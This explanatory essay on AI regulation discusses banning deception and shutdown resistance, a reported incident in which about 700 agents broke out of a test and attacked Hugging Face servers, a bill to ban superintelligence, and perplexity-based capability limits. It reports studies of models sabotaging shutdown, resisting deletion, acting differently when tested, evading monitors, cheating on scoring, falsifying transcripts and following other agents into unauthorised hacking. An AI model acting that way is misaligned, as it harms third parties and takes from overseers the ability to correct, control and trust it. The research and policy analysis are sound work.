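A model's ability to misbehave can differ widely from its tendency to do so. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 among the best models it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected. But when the company monitored its own staff's use of the model, it caught the model working around filters or permission checks in fewer than one in 10,000 outputs. The Beijing red line forbids systems that are "able" to consistently mislead their designers or regulators, so it might cover a model that almost never does so.

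A narrower rule could ban a system from misleading its developer, its operator or a regulator about what it has done, what it can do, or whether it is following instructions. It would still allow a system to write fiction or bluff at poker. It would need an exception for researchers who ask a model to deceive them, for example to test a lie detector.

Ordinary users are harder to protect because the business running a chatbot may instruct it to mislead them. Mythos 5.1 follows such instructions more often than other recent Claude models when it judges the falsehood fairly harmless. Legislators would have to decide whether the developer or the business is responsible for the lie.

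### What counts as deception

The simplest definition of deception covers any false statement. An inspector would only have to compare what a model said with the facts, but a ban based on this definition would punish honest mistakes, which language models often make. It would also miss an agent that reports nine successful tests and leaves out a tenth that failed.

A second definition covers statements that the model represents as false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests for this by asking a model about a fact in neutral terms, then giving it a prompt that pressures it to lie. The researchers treat the neutral answer as the model's belief if it is consistent with the model's answers to related questions. They count the model as lying if it contradicts that belief under pressure, but not if it gives the same wrong answer both times.

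This matches the everyday meaning of lying, but a model that misleads people consistently would pass. Researchers also build probes to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity, but a probe's accuracy is limited by the quality of the examples used to train it. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to label such examples. The agents mislabelled 21 percent of the deceptive examples when the probe would monitor the agents themselves, and 7 percent when it would monitor another agent or a human employee.

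A third type of definition is based on effects. *AI Deception* (2023) counts a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. *AI Deception* (2025), a separate survey with the same main title, adds that the false belief must lead people to act in ways that benefit the system. Neither definition requires proof of intent, and both can cover omissions. But they also cover much ordinary flattery, such as a chatbot that retains users by overpraising their business plans.

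Zhang and colleagues use a more practical test for agents that work through software tools. They treat a false statement as covert only if the agent had already seen the right answer in a tool's output. An omission counts as covert only if it concerns the agent's own removal and the agent did similar work properly. An inspector could check these conditions against a log without any theory of what models believe. The test suits a rule against agents misleading their overseers, but it doesn't work for a chatbot's claims about politics or medicine, where no log shows what the model had learned.

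### Training a model not to deceive

The best-known attempt to reduce deception by training came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour. In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues reported training OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about written principles against deception before acting. They then measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

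Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate fell roughly thirtyfold, from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini, but a few serious failures remained. The trained models also remarked more often that they were being tested, which accounts for some of the improvement.

The researchers designed these tests to provoke covert behaviour, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary use. But o3 would have exceeded a legal limit of one in a thousand on these tests even after training meant to reduce such behaviour.

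### Why models resist shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. Claude and Gemini models complied almost every time.

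Palisade later tried firmer wording that put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". Most models resisted less, but Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93 to 97 percent, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*.

Sceptics think these models were confused about their instructions rather than trying to survive. The models had instructions to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When other researchers rewrote the instructions to make clear that shutdown came first, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs, even when told that a newer model would replace it. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* also reports that models always complied in simple scenarios if their instructions contained no conflicting goals.

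People can accept these results and still worry about shutdown resistance, because a system doesn't need a survival instinct to resist. A system with almost any goal has a reason to stay on until it achieves that goal. Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in 2021 for most of the goals that a simple mathematical agent could have. Clear instructions solve the problem only when the person writing them has foreseen the conflict between the goal and shutdown.

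Findings also differ on how much the wording of prompts matters. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which sabotage almost disappeared when the prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal. The DeepMind team added that companies almost never use such language. But Dawn Song, whose team studied whether models protect one another, told Fortune that her prompts didn't contain it. In her experiments, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had worked well with.

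The largest test so far suggests that both explanations are partly right. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 models through 142 scenarios in which a simulated person asks an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion or give up computing power. They counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason. Agents did this in 26.4 percent of 6,944 episodes, and in 70 percent of those cases the person did not get the outcome they needed.

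The researchers then changed one condition at a time. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of episodes in which it blocked the outcome fell from 24 to 12 percent. The share in which it cited its own fate fell from 10 to 3 percent, while the share in which it cited the task stayed at 12 percent. The task also matters. Agents told to uninstall themselves and delete their memory resisted in 10 percent of episodes, but in 54 percent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.

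Why an agent resists shutdown may not matter much to a regulator, since an agent that disables its off switch keeps running even if it only does so to finish a task. The reason matters more to the developer who has to fix the problem. Backing up the notes can make the clinic's agent safer, but that would not help with an agent that resists deletion to preserve itself.

### The Hugging Face incident

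On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know which model was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models had escaped from a test and carried out the attack.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can attack software. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals to measure their full ability and was not using the safeguards that protect its public products. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

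OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to May, when agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. By July, agents that could not solve their tasks were looking for ways to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among these 198.

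OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

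OpenAI's first statement described models "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test. But according to METR, the agents had already worked out the answers and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, in case the scorer rejected answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, while some refused. One agent paused over whether it had permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent told it to.

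Other developers have had similar accidents. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Which ban the agents would have broken

| Proposed ban | Would the incident have broken it? |
|---|---|
| Ability to carry out serious cyberattacks alone | Probably, if the damage was serious enough and the ban covered models kept in-house |
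| Seeking undue power | Arguably, since some agents gathered access that their own tasks didn't require |
| Self-replication | Apparently not, since the agents spread messages and tools rather than copies of the model |
| Resisting shutdown | Apparently not, since the agents were pursuing a test score |
| Deceiving overseers | It depends on the definition |

The agents tried to deceive. They looked for ways to make cheating look legitimate, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. But they were trying to fool scoring software that wasn't running the check they wanted to defeat. They may have deceived nobody under a definition based on effects, though the attempt would be enough under one based on what a model represents as false. A rule meant to protect oversight should cover attempts to deceive automated overseers as well as people, since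 companies increasingly use software to supervise AI.

A propensity ban would face another difficulty, because testers measure propensities in ordinary conditions and ExploitGym was not an ordinary test. OpenAI later measured how often its model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. A regulator who tested only the product might have found almost none of the dangerous behavior that the model showed in the laboratory.

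Computer crime law already forbids breaking into other people's systems, but legislators wrote it for people who intend to do so, and no one at OpenAI directed this attack. California's lawsuit instead alleges that the company failed to secure and monitor its tests, a claim that does not depend on the agents' goals.

### No agreed signs of losing control

Legislators care about deception and shutdown resistance mostly because either could lead to loss of control over AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, found that experts have not agreed on which capabilities and propensities could cause loss of control, what smaller skills make them up, or at what level they become dangerous. There is also no accepted way to judge combinations, such as moderate hacking skill with a moderate tendency to deceive.

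Official documents even define loss of control differently. The EU's code of practice refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, covers only cases with no clear path to regaining control. The case of OpenAI's agents would arguably meet the first definition, since OpenAI could not reliably direct them. It would not meet the second, because OpenAI stopped the runs and restricted access to the research model.

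A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a broader definition that includes any system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. That would cover the Hugging Face attack, but also an agent that buys groceries when asked only to compare prices. The bill uses the definition to decide what officials should evaluate, and such broad wording suits evaluation better than a ban.

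Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, but only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate the harm. A legislator who set a maximum level of deception to prevent a catastrophe would therefore largely be guessing.

### Permitted rates

A law could permit deception or shutdown resistance up to a stated rate, as food regulators permit traces of some contaminants. Developers already publish figures that look suitable. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5 tried to get around safeguards, or more rarely to use a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. In September, it reported the same upper limit for workarounds by Mythos 5.1. In both cases, the company said the models were trying to finish users' tasks rather than pursue their own aims.

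These rates are reassuring, but they include only the misbehavior that monitors caught, and a low rate can still mean many incidents. At a rate of one in 10,000, a model that produced 50 million completions a day would misbehave 5,000 times each day. A law would also have to account for severity, since one break-in matters more than a thousand cases of an agent exaggerating how carefully it checked a spreadsheet.

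The measured rate also depends heavily on the scoring. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that its rates change with two cut-offs the researchers chose, one for whether an answer is coherent enough to score and one for whether it counts as misaligned. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest rates of self-preservation, at 61 percent. In 43 percent of those cases, the agent handed the decision back to the person. Many people would consider that polite, but the researchers counted it as delay because the person had delegated the decision.

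Even with an agreed score, verifying that misbehavior is rare takes many test runs. To be 95 percent confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one run in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 independent runs with no misbehavior. The Hugging Face agents were not independent, because they found one another's messages, shared methods and persuaded one another to continue. Tests of isolated agents might therefore have badly underestimated what a thousand of them would do together.

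Rates are still useful for comparing models on the same test. Zhang and colleagues found rates from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a gap far too large for scoring to explain. A regulator could require developers to publish such results and explain bad ones without setting a legal limit on the rate.

### Design standards and penalties

A design standard would regulate the conditions in which a model works. Stix and colleagues recommend this approach because it doesn't depend on knowing which traits are dangerous. They would limit where companies deploy a system and give it only the tools and permissions its task requires.

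The shutdown experiments support a similar rule, that no shutdown should depend on the agent's cooperation. A law could reasonably require this, and an inspector could check it without measuring the model's propensities. When an agent had to carry out the unwelcome step itself, it blocked the outcome in 82 percent of the cases of self-preservation in the main scenarios. When the step would go ahead unless the agent interfered, the agent blocked the outcome in fewer than half of such cases. Agents still interfered sometimes, so developers would also need to protect the shutdown mechanism.

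The Hugging Face incident shows the limits of design rules. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents from the internet and from one another, but they got past both barriers. OpenAI would still have complied with a standard that only required the design to include isolation. Regulators would need to have skilled attackers test the barriers, and to require monitoring in case the barriers fail.

OpenAI had such monitoring for many of its training runs but not for this test. The company estimates that its current system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for tests of comparably capable models that use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish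 within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Legislators could turn rules like these into law with little change.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes related measures to make AI systems follow the law, including certification in high-risk fields and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case would let a developer show that its safeguards fit its own system, but someone independent would have to check the argument.

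Punishing incidents gives developers a reason to prevent dangers that no standard covers. But the punishment comes after the damage, and heavy penalties for every incident could encourage companies to hide accidents. METR acknowledged that it considered, while drafting its report, whether its findings might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators.

Penalising companies for ignoring warnings would avoid much of that problem. An OpenAI team noticed the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June, according to OpenAI, a security alert led staff to agents using the message board during a test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A law could require a company to investigate such signs, pause the work and report what it finds. Penalties could be severe for concealment and lighter for accidents the company reports promptly. The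 select agent program already relies on such prompt reporting.

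## Banning superintelligence or capping general ability

Rules on AI helping with weapons, improving itself or deceiving people require legislators to foresee a particular danger. A limit on overall ability wouldn't require this foresight, because a system that can't outdo people at most things is unlikely to overpower them, whatever its tendencies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, which they define in words, while OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on a numerical limit.

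### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. It still had no number then, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Like Khanna's proposal, it will have to start over when the new Congress meets in January.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, gives two alternative definitions of superintelligence. A system qualifies if its cognitive abilities match or surpass those of people in many fields, or if it "can easily be modified" to reach that level. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the United States government. The bill would ban both developing and deploying such a system, so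 it would apply even to a model that a company never released.

The bill also bans systems with what Casar calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists three: the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

All other advanced AI development would pause until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Companies would then submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it publicly. The department would monitor leading systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

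Anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, four times the usual maximum for possessing anthrax without registration. The sponsors compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

### Whether models already on sale would be illegal

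"Superintelligence" usually means AI that goes well beyond human ability. Roll Call describes it as AI that would surpass AGI, which would equal human reasoning. The bill's first definition requires a system only to match people, so it describes AGI. OpenAI's definition is far more demanding. According to gentic.news, the company has used the word for systems capable of "outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI".

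Whether today's public models meet the bill's definition depends on which people a regulator compares them with.

| Standard | Do leading public models meet it? |
|---|---|
| An average adult, on most tasks done at a computer | Very probably |
| A skilled professional, in most fields | Arguable; they match specialists at many coding tasks but do much worse at work that needs judgement |
| The smartest people, using AI themselves | No |
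| Able to disempower humanity | Almost certainly not, but no direct test exists |

The precursor list would cover more models than either definition. If meaningful help with making a known weapon counts as uplift in design, Anthropic's newest model would be illegal based on the company's own September assessment, unless the law accepted the model's filters as a remedy. Almost any language model has the capacity to deceive. An agent that edits the file containing its own instructions arguably modifies its own functions.

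Read literally, the list would ban practically every leading model. Casar evidently doesn't intend that, since he told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. A regulator could read the list more narrowly, but engineers facing 20 years in prison need to know in advance what it bans. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give fair notice of what it forbids.

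The lawyer who criticised outcome-based AGI bans recommended banning precursors, provided someone can measure them. The precursor "able to deceive humans" needs a threshold before anyone can measure it.

Evaluators can't safely test the definition based on disempowerment by letting a system try to disempower humanity. They would have to test for the component skills instead, and Stix and colleagues found that experts don't agree on what those are. The word "undermining" is also much easier to satisfy than the rest of the definition. A model that produces persuasive false news in large quantities might undermine a government without coming close to disempowering humanity.

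### Modification, removal and destruction

Without the clause on systems that "can easily be modified", a developer could switch off a model's memory or access to tools before testing and restore them afterwards.

It is hard to decide which changes to a model count as easy. Undoing its safety training is cheap enough to count, and connecting it to a search engine and a code editor takes an afternoon. Further reinforcement learning can raise a model's abilities much more, but it takes expertise and a lot of computing power. If regulators counted that as easy too, they would be banning models because of what later models built from them might do.

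The EU's image ban covers results that users can get without "significant technical modification", which also leaves room for dispute. But European regulators can check whether a modified tool produces one kind of image, while an American regulator would have to predict how much modification could improve a model's general ability. That amount would also change as developers publish cheaper ways to improve models, so a legal model could become illegal even if its owner did nothing.

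Removing dangerous capabilities is harder than the bill implies. Sanders and Casar give two examples, subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Whether a cyberattack is authorised depends on the customer's permission, but a model uses the same skills either way. Moonshot tried to remove Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill, but most of it remained. The new department would therefore often have to choose between accepting safeguards and ordering a company to scrap a useful model.

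The sponsors have described the bill's treatment of a system's ability to subvert shutdown in two ways. In their summary, it is something the department would require to be removed. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the 3 September press release from Sanders's Senate office, it is enough to bring a system under the ban. These descriptions leave unclear whether a company whose model resisted shutdown in a test would have to fix the model or would already have committed a crime.

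Destroying a model is simple in principle, since a company can delete the parameters. But the department could destroy only models whose copies it can find, which excludes any open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### The argument over the bill

The sponsors' main argument is that companies are losing control of their systems. In the press release, they cite the Hugging Face attack, quote the agents' messages to one another, and criticize OpenAI for taking nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Sanders called it irresponsible to let companies make products more advanced when company leaders admit they don't fully understand them.

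The sponsors also say they are making companies keep their promises. Meta and OpenAI have written that they would stop development if they could not make a system safe, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders's Senate office argues that none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep these commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, which supports the complaint. Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk.

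These are good reasons for regulating AI companies, but they don't all support banning superintelligence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not superintelligent under most definitions, and better isolation and monitoring might have stopped them. The incident supports the sponsors indirectly, because if companies cannot contain today's models, they have little basis for promising to contain much more capable ones.

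Some groups that share the sponsors' worries have reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Casar acknowledged another objection, which he said came partly from the tech industry, that the United States should not pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek one and to use export controls to keep others from developing superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not wait for an agreement.

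President Trump, who could veto the bill, told the United Nations that week that whoever wins superintelligence wins. He also repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. When Sanders announced the bill, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said it was unclear how much support it would get.

A ban could also be conditional. A draft bill on data centres from Sanders's Senate office (2026) quotes a call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, along with strong public support. Under the September bill, the ban on superintelligence would be permanent and only the wider pause would end. A permanent ban is easier to defend if the danger is that machines would outclass people at all, while a conditional ban makes more sense if the danger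 comes from poor safety methods, which can improve.

### What perplexity measures

A regulator who wanted to avoid arguing about what counts as human-level could use *perplexity*, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. The model reads text it was not trained on, one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The score depends only on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, written here as p₁ to p_N for a text of N tokens:

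log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, whose natural logarithm is −4.61. Dividing by four and dropping the minus sign gives a log-perplexity of 1.15, and exponentiating that gives a perplexity of about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between roughly three equally likely options. A better model would have a lower perplexity. For example, it might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, for a log-perplexity of 0.80 and a perplexity of 2.2.

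Developers call log-perplexity *cross-entropy loss*, or just *loss*. They measure it on the *base model*, which is the model after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that loss captures the main source of AI's progress. In his view, most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, an enormous amount of data. He published OpenAI's own loss figures, measured on a fixed sample of the company's code. They were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

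If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the mathematics model. That increase looks small compared with the difference in what the two models can do, so a regulator would have to set any limit to within a few hundredths.

### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross each limit until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone, such as developing a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects further transformative capabilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, although he doesn't know which ones, and he expects current methods of checking models to work less well by then.

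In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

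According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, OpenAI argued for a limit partly because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. That is close to Sanders's position, but OpenAI would let capability rise in stages and leave society to decide how far it should go.

OpenAI has not proposed a figure for the first limit, an inspector to check it or a penalty for breaking it. According to Constantin, the company says it suspended work on its strongest models in September because an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. This helps explain why it wants rivals to accept the same limits.

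A limit on loss would be easier to check than the Sanders definition. An inspector could measure a base model's loss on a secret text without clever prompts or a panel of experts, and two inspectors using the same text and method would get almost the same result. Developers also track loss during training, so a company could see itself approaching the limit and stop before crossing it.

Perplexity also reflects better training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR calling perplexity a natural metric "to track and create limits around".

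### Different tokens, different scores

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. In the example above, the first model gave the whole text a probability of 0.01. If another company's model gave the text the same probability but divided it into six tokens instead of four, that model's log-perplexity would be 0.77 instead of 1.15, although it predicted the text no better.

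Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple per-token limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. The arithmetic is indeed easy, since dividing by characters instead of tokens removes the problem.

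Companies would also need to measure loss on the same text. Anthropic published its own loss figures in December, but it measures loss on its own data and in its own units. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), outsiders can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the publication of OpenAI's data but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. He regards loss as an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

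One drawback is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code, solve scientific problems and work as agents. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports the index scores, and *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese technology column (极客慢生活, 2026), gives the losses.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's capability score |
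|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed in 2023 on a limit of 0.90, just below GPT-4's loss, it would have allowed o1 and o3 but blocked GPT-4.5, which was less capable than either. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so almost all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

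Another drawback is that a company can make its loss look worse without weakening its model. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is.

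A company could also raise a model's measured loss more subtly. If a model with a loss of 0.76 gave a one-in-a-million probability to one token in every hundred, its loss would rise to about 0.89, nearly back to GPT-4's level. An inspector could catch this by checking whether a few tokens account for much of the loss, but a handicap spread over more tokens would be harder to detect. The company could also submit a model for measurement, then continue the same training and call the rest a later stage.

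Manheim concedes that sabotage is easy but thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives. Companies normally want high benchmark scores, but a cap on ability would give them a reason to want low ones, whatever the measure. They could also game the index that Kaplan used, by making a model fail exam questions on purpose.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that, if the limit kept companies from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models learn the wrong goals. If a model can earn rewards by cheating, it may learn to cheat. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技. According to 极客慢生活, Anthropic found in 2025 that models which had learned to cheat at programming also began to deceive people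 and evade monitoring.

All three objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone. But Pachocki had also mentioned "other measurements", so the two companies may disagree less than they appear to. Kaplan wants to keep tracking loss and add three measures: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He thinks these could support a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a waiting period after a new model finishes training.

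His additions are closer to what people fear but much harder to measure, as METR found when it tried to estimate the speed-up at Anthropic.

### How much a cap would slow progress

Ivanov roughly estimated how much progress would continue under a cap by examining 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He compared their losses, adjusted for differences in tokens, with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models as a group.

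Progress at a fixed loss was therefore 52 percent as fast as progress overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for the leading closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Kaplan predicts that companies under a cap would invest more in every other way of improving models, so the slowdown might be smaller. Halving the speed would still give safety researchers twice as long to prepare for a given level of ability.

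Pretraining loss matters more now than it did when OpenAI trained o1 and o3. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of OpenAI's data, fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Kaplan's most striking examples come from the slow period, when a limit on pretraining would have restricted little because pretraining was barely improving.

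METR's figures also show that there may be little time to agree on a limit. At the new pace, a company whose best model has a loss of 0.76 would take under five months to reach 0.70, the start of the range Pachocki singled out. At the old pace, it would take nearly three years.

The acceleration is less certain than the seven-fold figure suggests. The steeper line covers less than a year and only a few models, all tested on one company's code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Ord also worried that newer models score well on code because they train on more of it, but Ivanov's results were similar for code and ordinary web text.

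### A definition or a number

Sanders and Casar's definition comes close to what people fear, but inspectors would disagree about whether a given model meets it. They could agree on a model's loss, but nobody knows what level of loss is dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of halting AI development, remarked that no one had predicted where on OpenAI's graph particular capabilities would appear. This gap between what inspectors can measure and what people fear is another form of the specification problem that researchers raised about limits on self-improvement.

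In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) address the related problem of defining which work by AI companies counts as improving AI. They set out three tests for such a definition: restricting the work it covers should slow progress substantially, the restriction should still do so when companies relabel their work to escape it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on what the definition covers.

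The Sanders definition would do well on the first test and badly on the third. A cap on loss would do moderately well on the first, poorly on the second, and well on the third if everyone used the same text and units. Westover and Sheffield observe that a simple definition covering everything an AI company does would pass all three tests, but they look for something narrower because it would also stop safety research and keep useful products from the public.

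They accept that a workable definition will include some harmless activities, because they think missing a dangerous one is worse. The same reasoning supports using loss to decide which models need scrutiny, rather than which are illegal. If a model below a stated loss had to pass an independent review before the company used it or trained it further, an overly cautious threshold would delay the company by some weeks. Under the Sanders bill, misclassifying a model could end the company.

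A review triggered by loss would still miss a model that became dangerous through reinforcement learning alone, as o3's score suggests is possible. To catch such a model, regulators could also require a review whenever a finished model's benchmark scores jump. Reviewers would then have to judge for themselves whether that particular model is too capable to control, because they couldn't determine this from the bill's definition or the number.

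## Can tests show that a model lacks a trait?

Reviewers deciding whether a model is over a legal limit would depend mostly on tests. One successful demonstration proves that a model has a dangerous capability, but enforcing a ban also requires evidence that the models still on the market lack it. Testers who fail to get a dangerous result may just have used the wrong prompts or stopped too early.

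Current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors. A model could behave worse than anything testers have found. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests reportedly missed that GPT-4o had become so agreeable that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Participants in a public competition also found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products already in use.

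### How hard testers try

Better prompts, extra tools, further training and more computing power can all raise a model's score on the same task. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) shows how much prompts matter. It measured how well models can tell a test from ordinary use by having them classify transcripts as tests or real conversations.

Earlier researchers had picked five questions that worked well on one model and used them on all the others. Li and colleagues started with 20 questions and tried all of the nearly 22,000 combinations of up to five on each model. They scored a model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

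The old questions underestimated some models by up to 0.08 on this scale, though GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing from the search for new questions. Nobody could have known beforehand which models the old questions would underestimate. Questions that worked very well on one model could be little better than guessing on another. A regulator using one standard set of questions could therefore wrongly conclude that a model lacks an ability.

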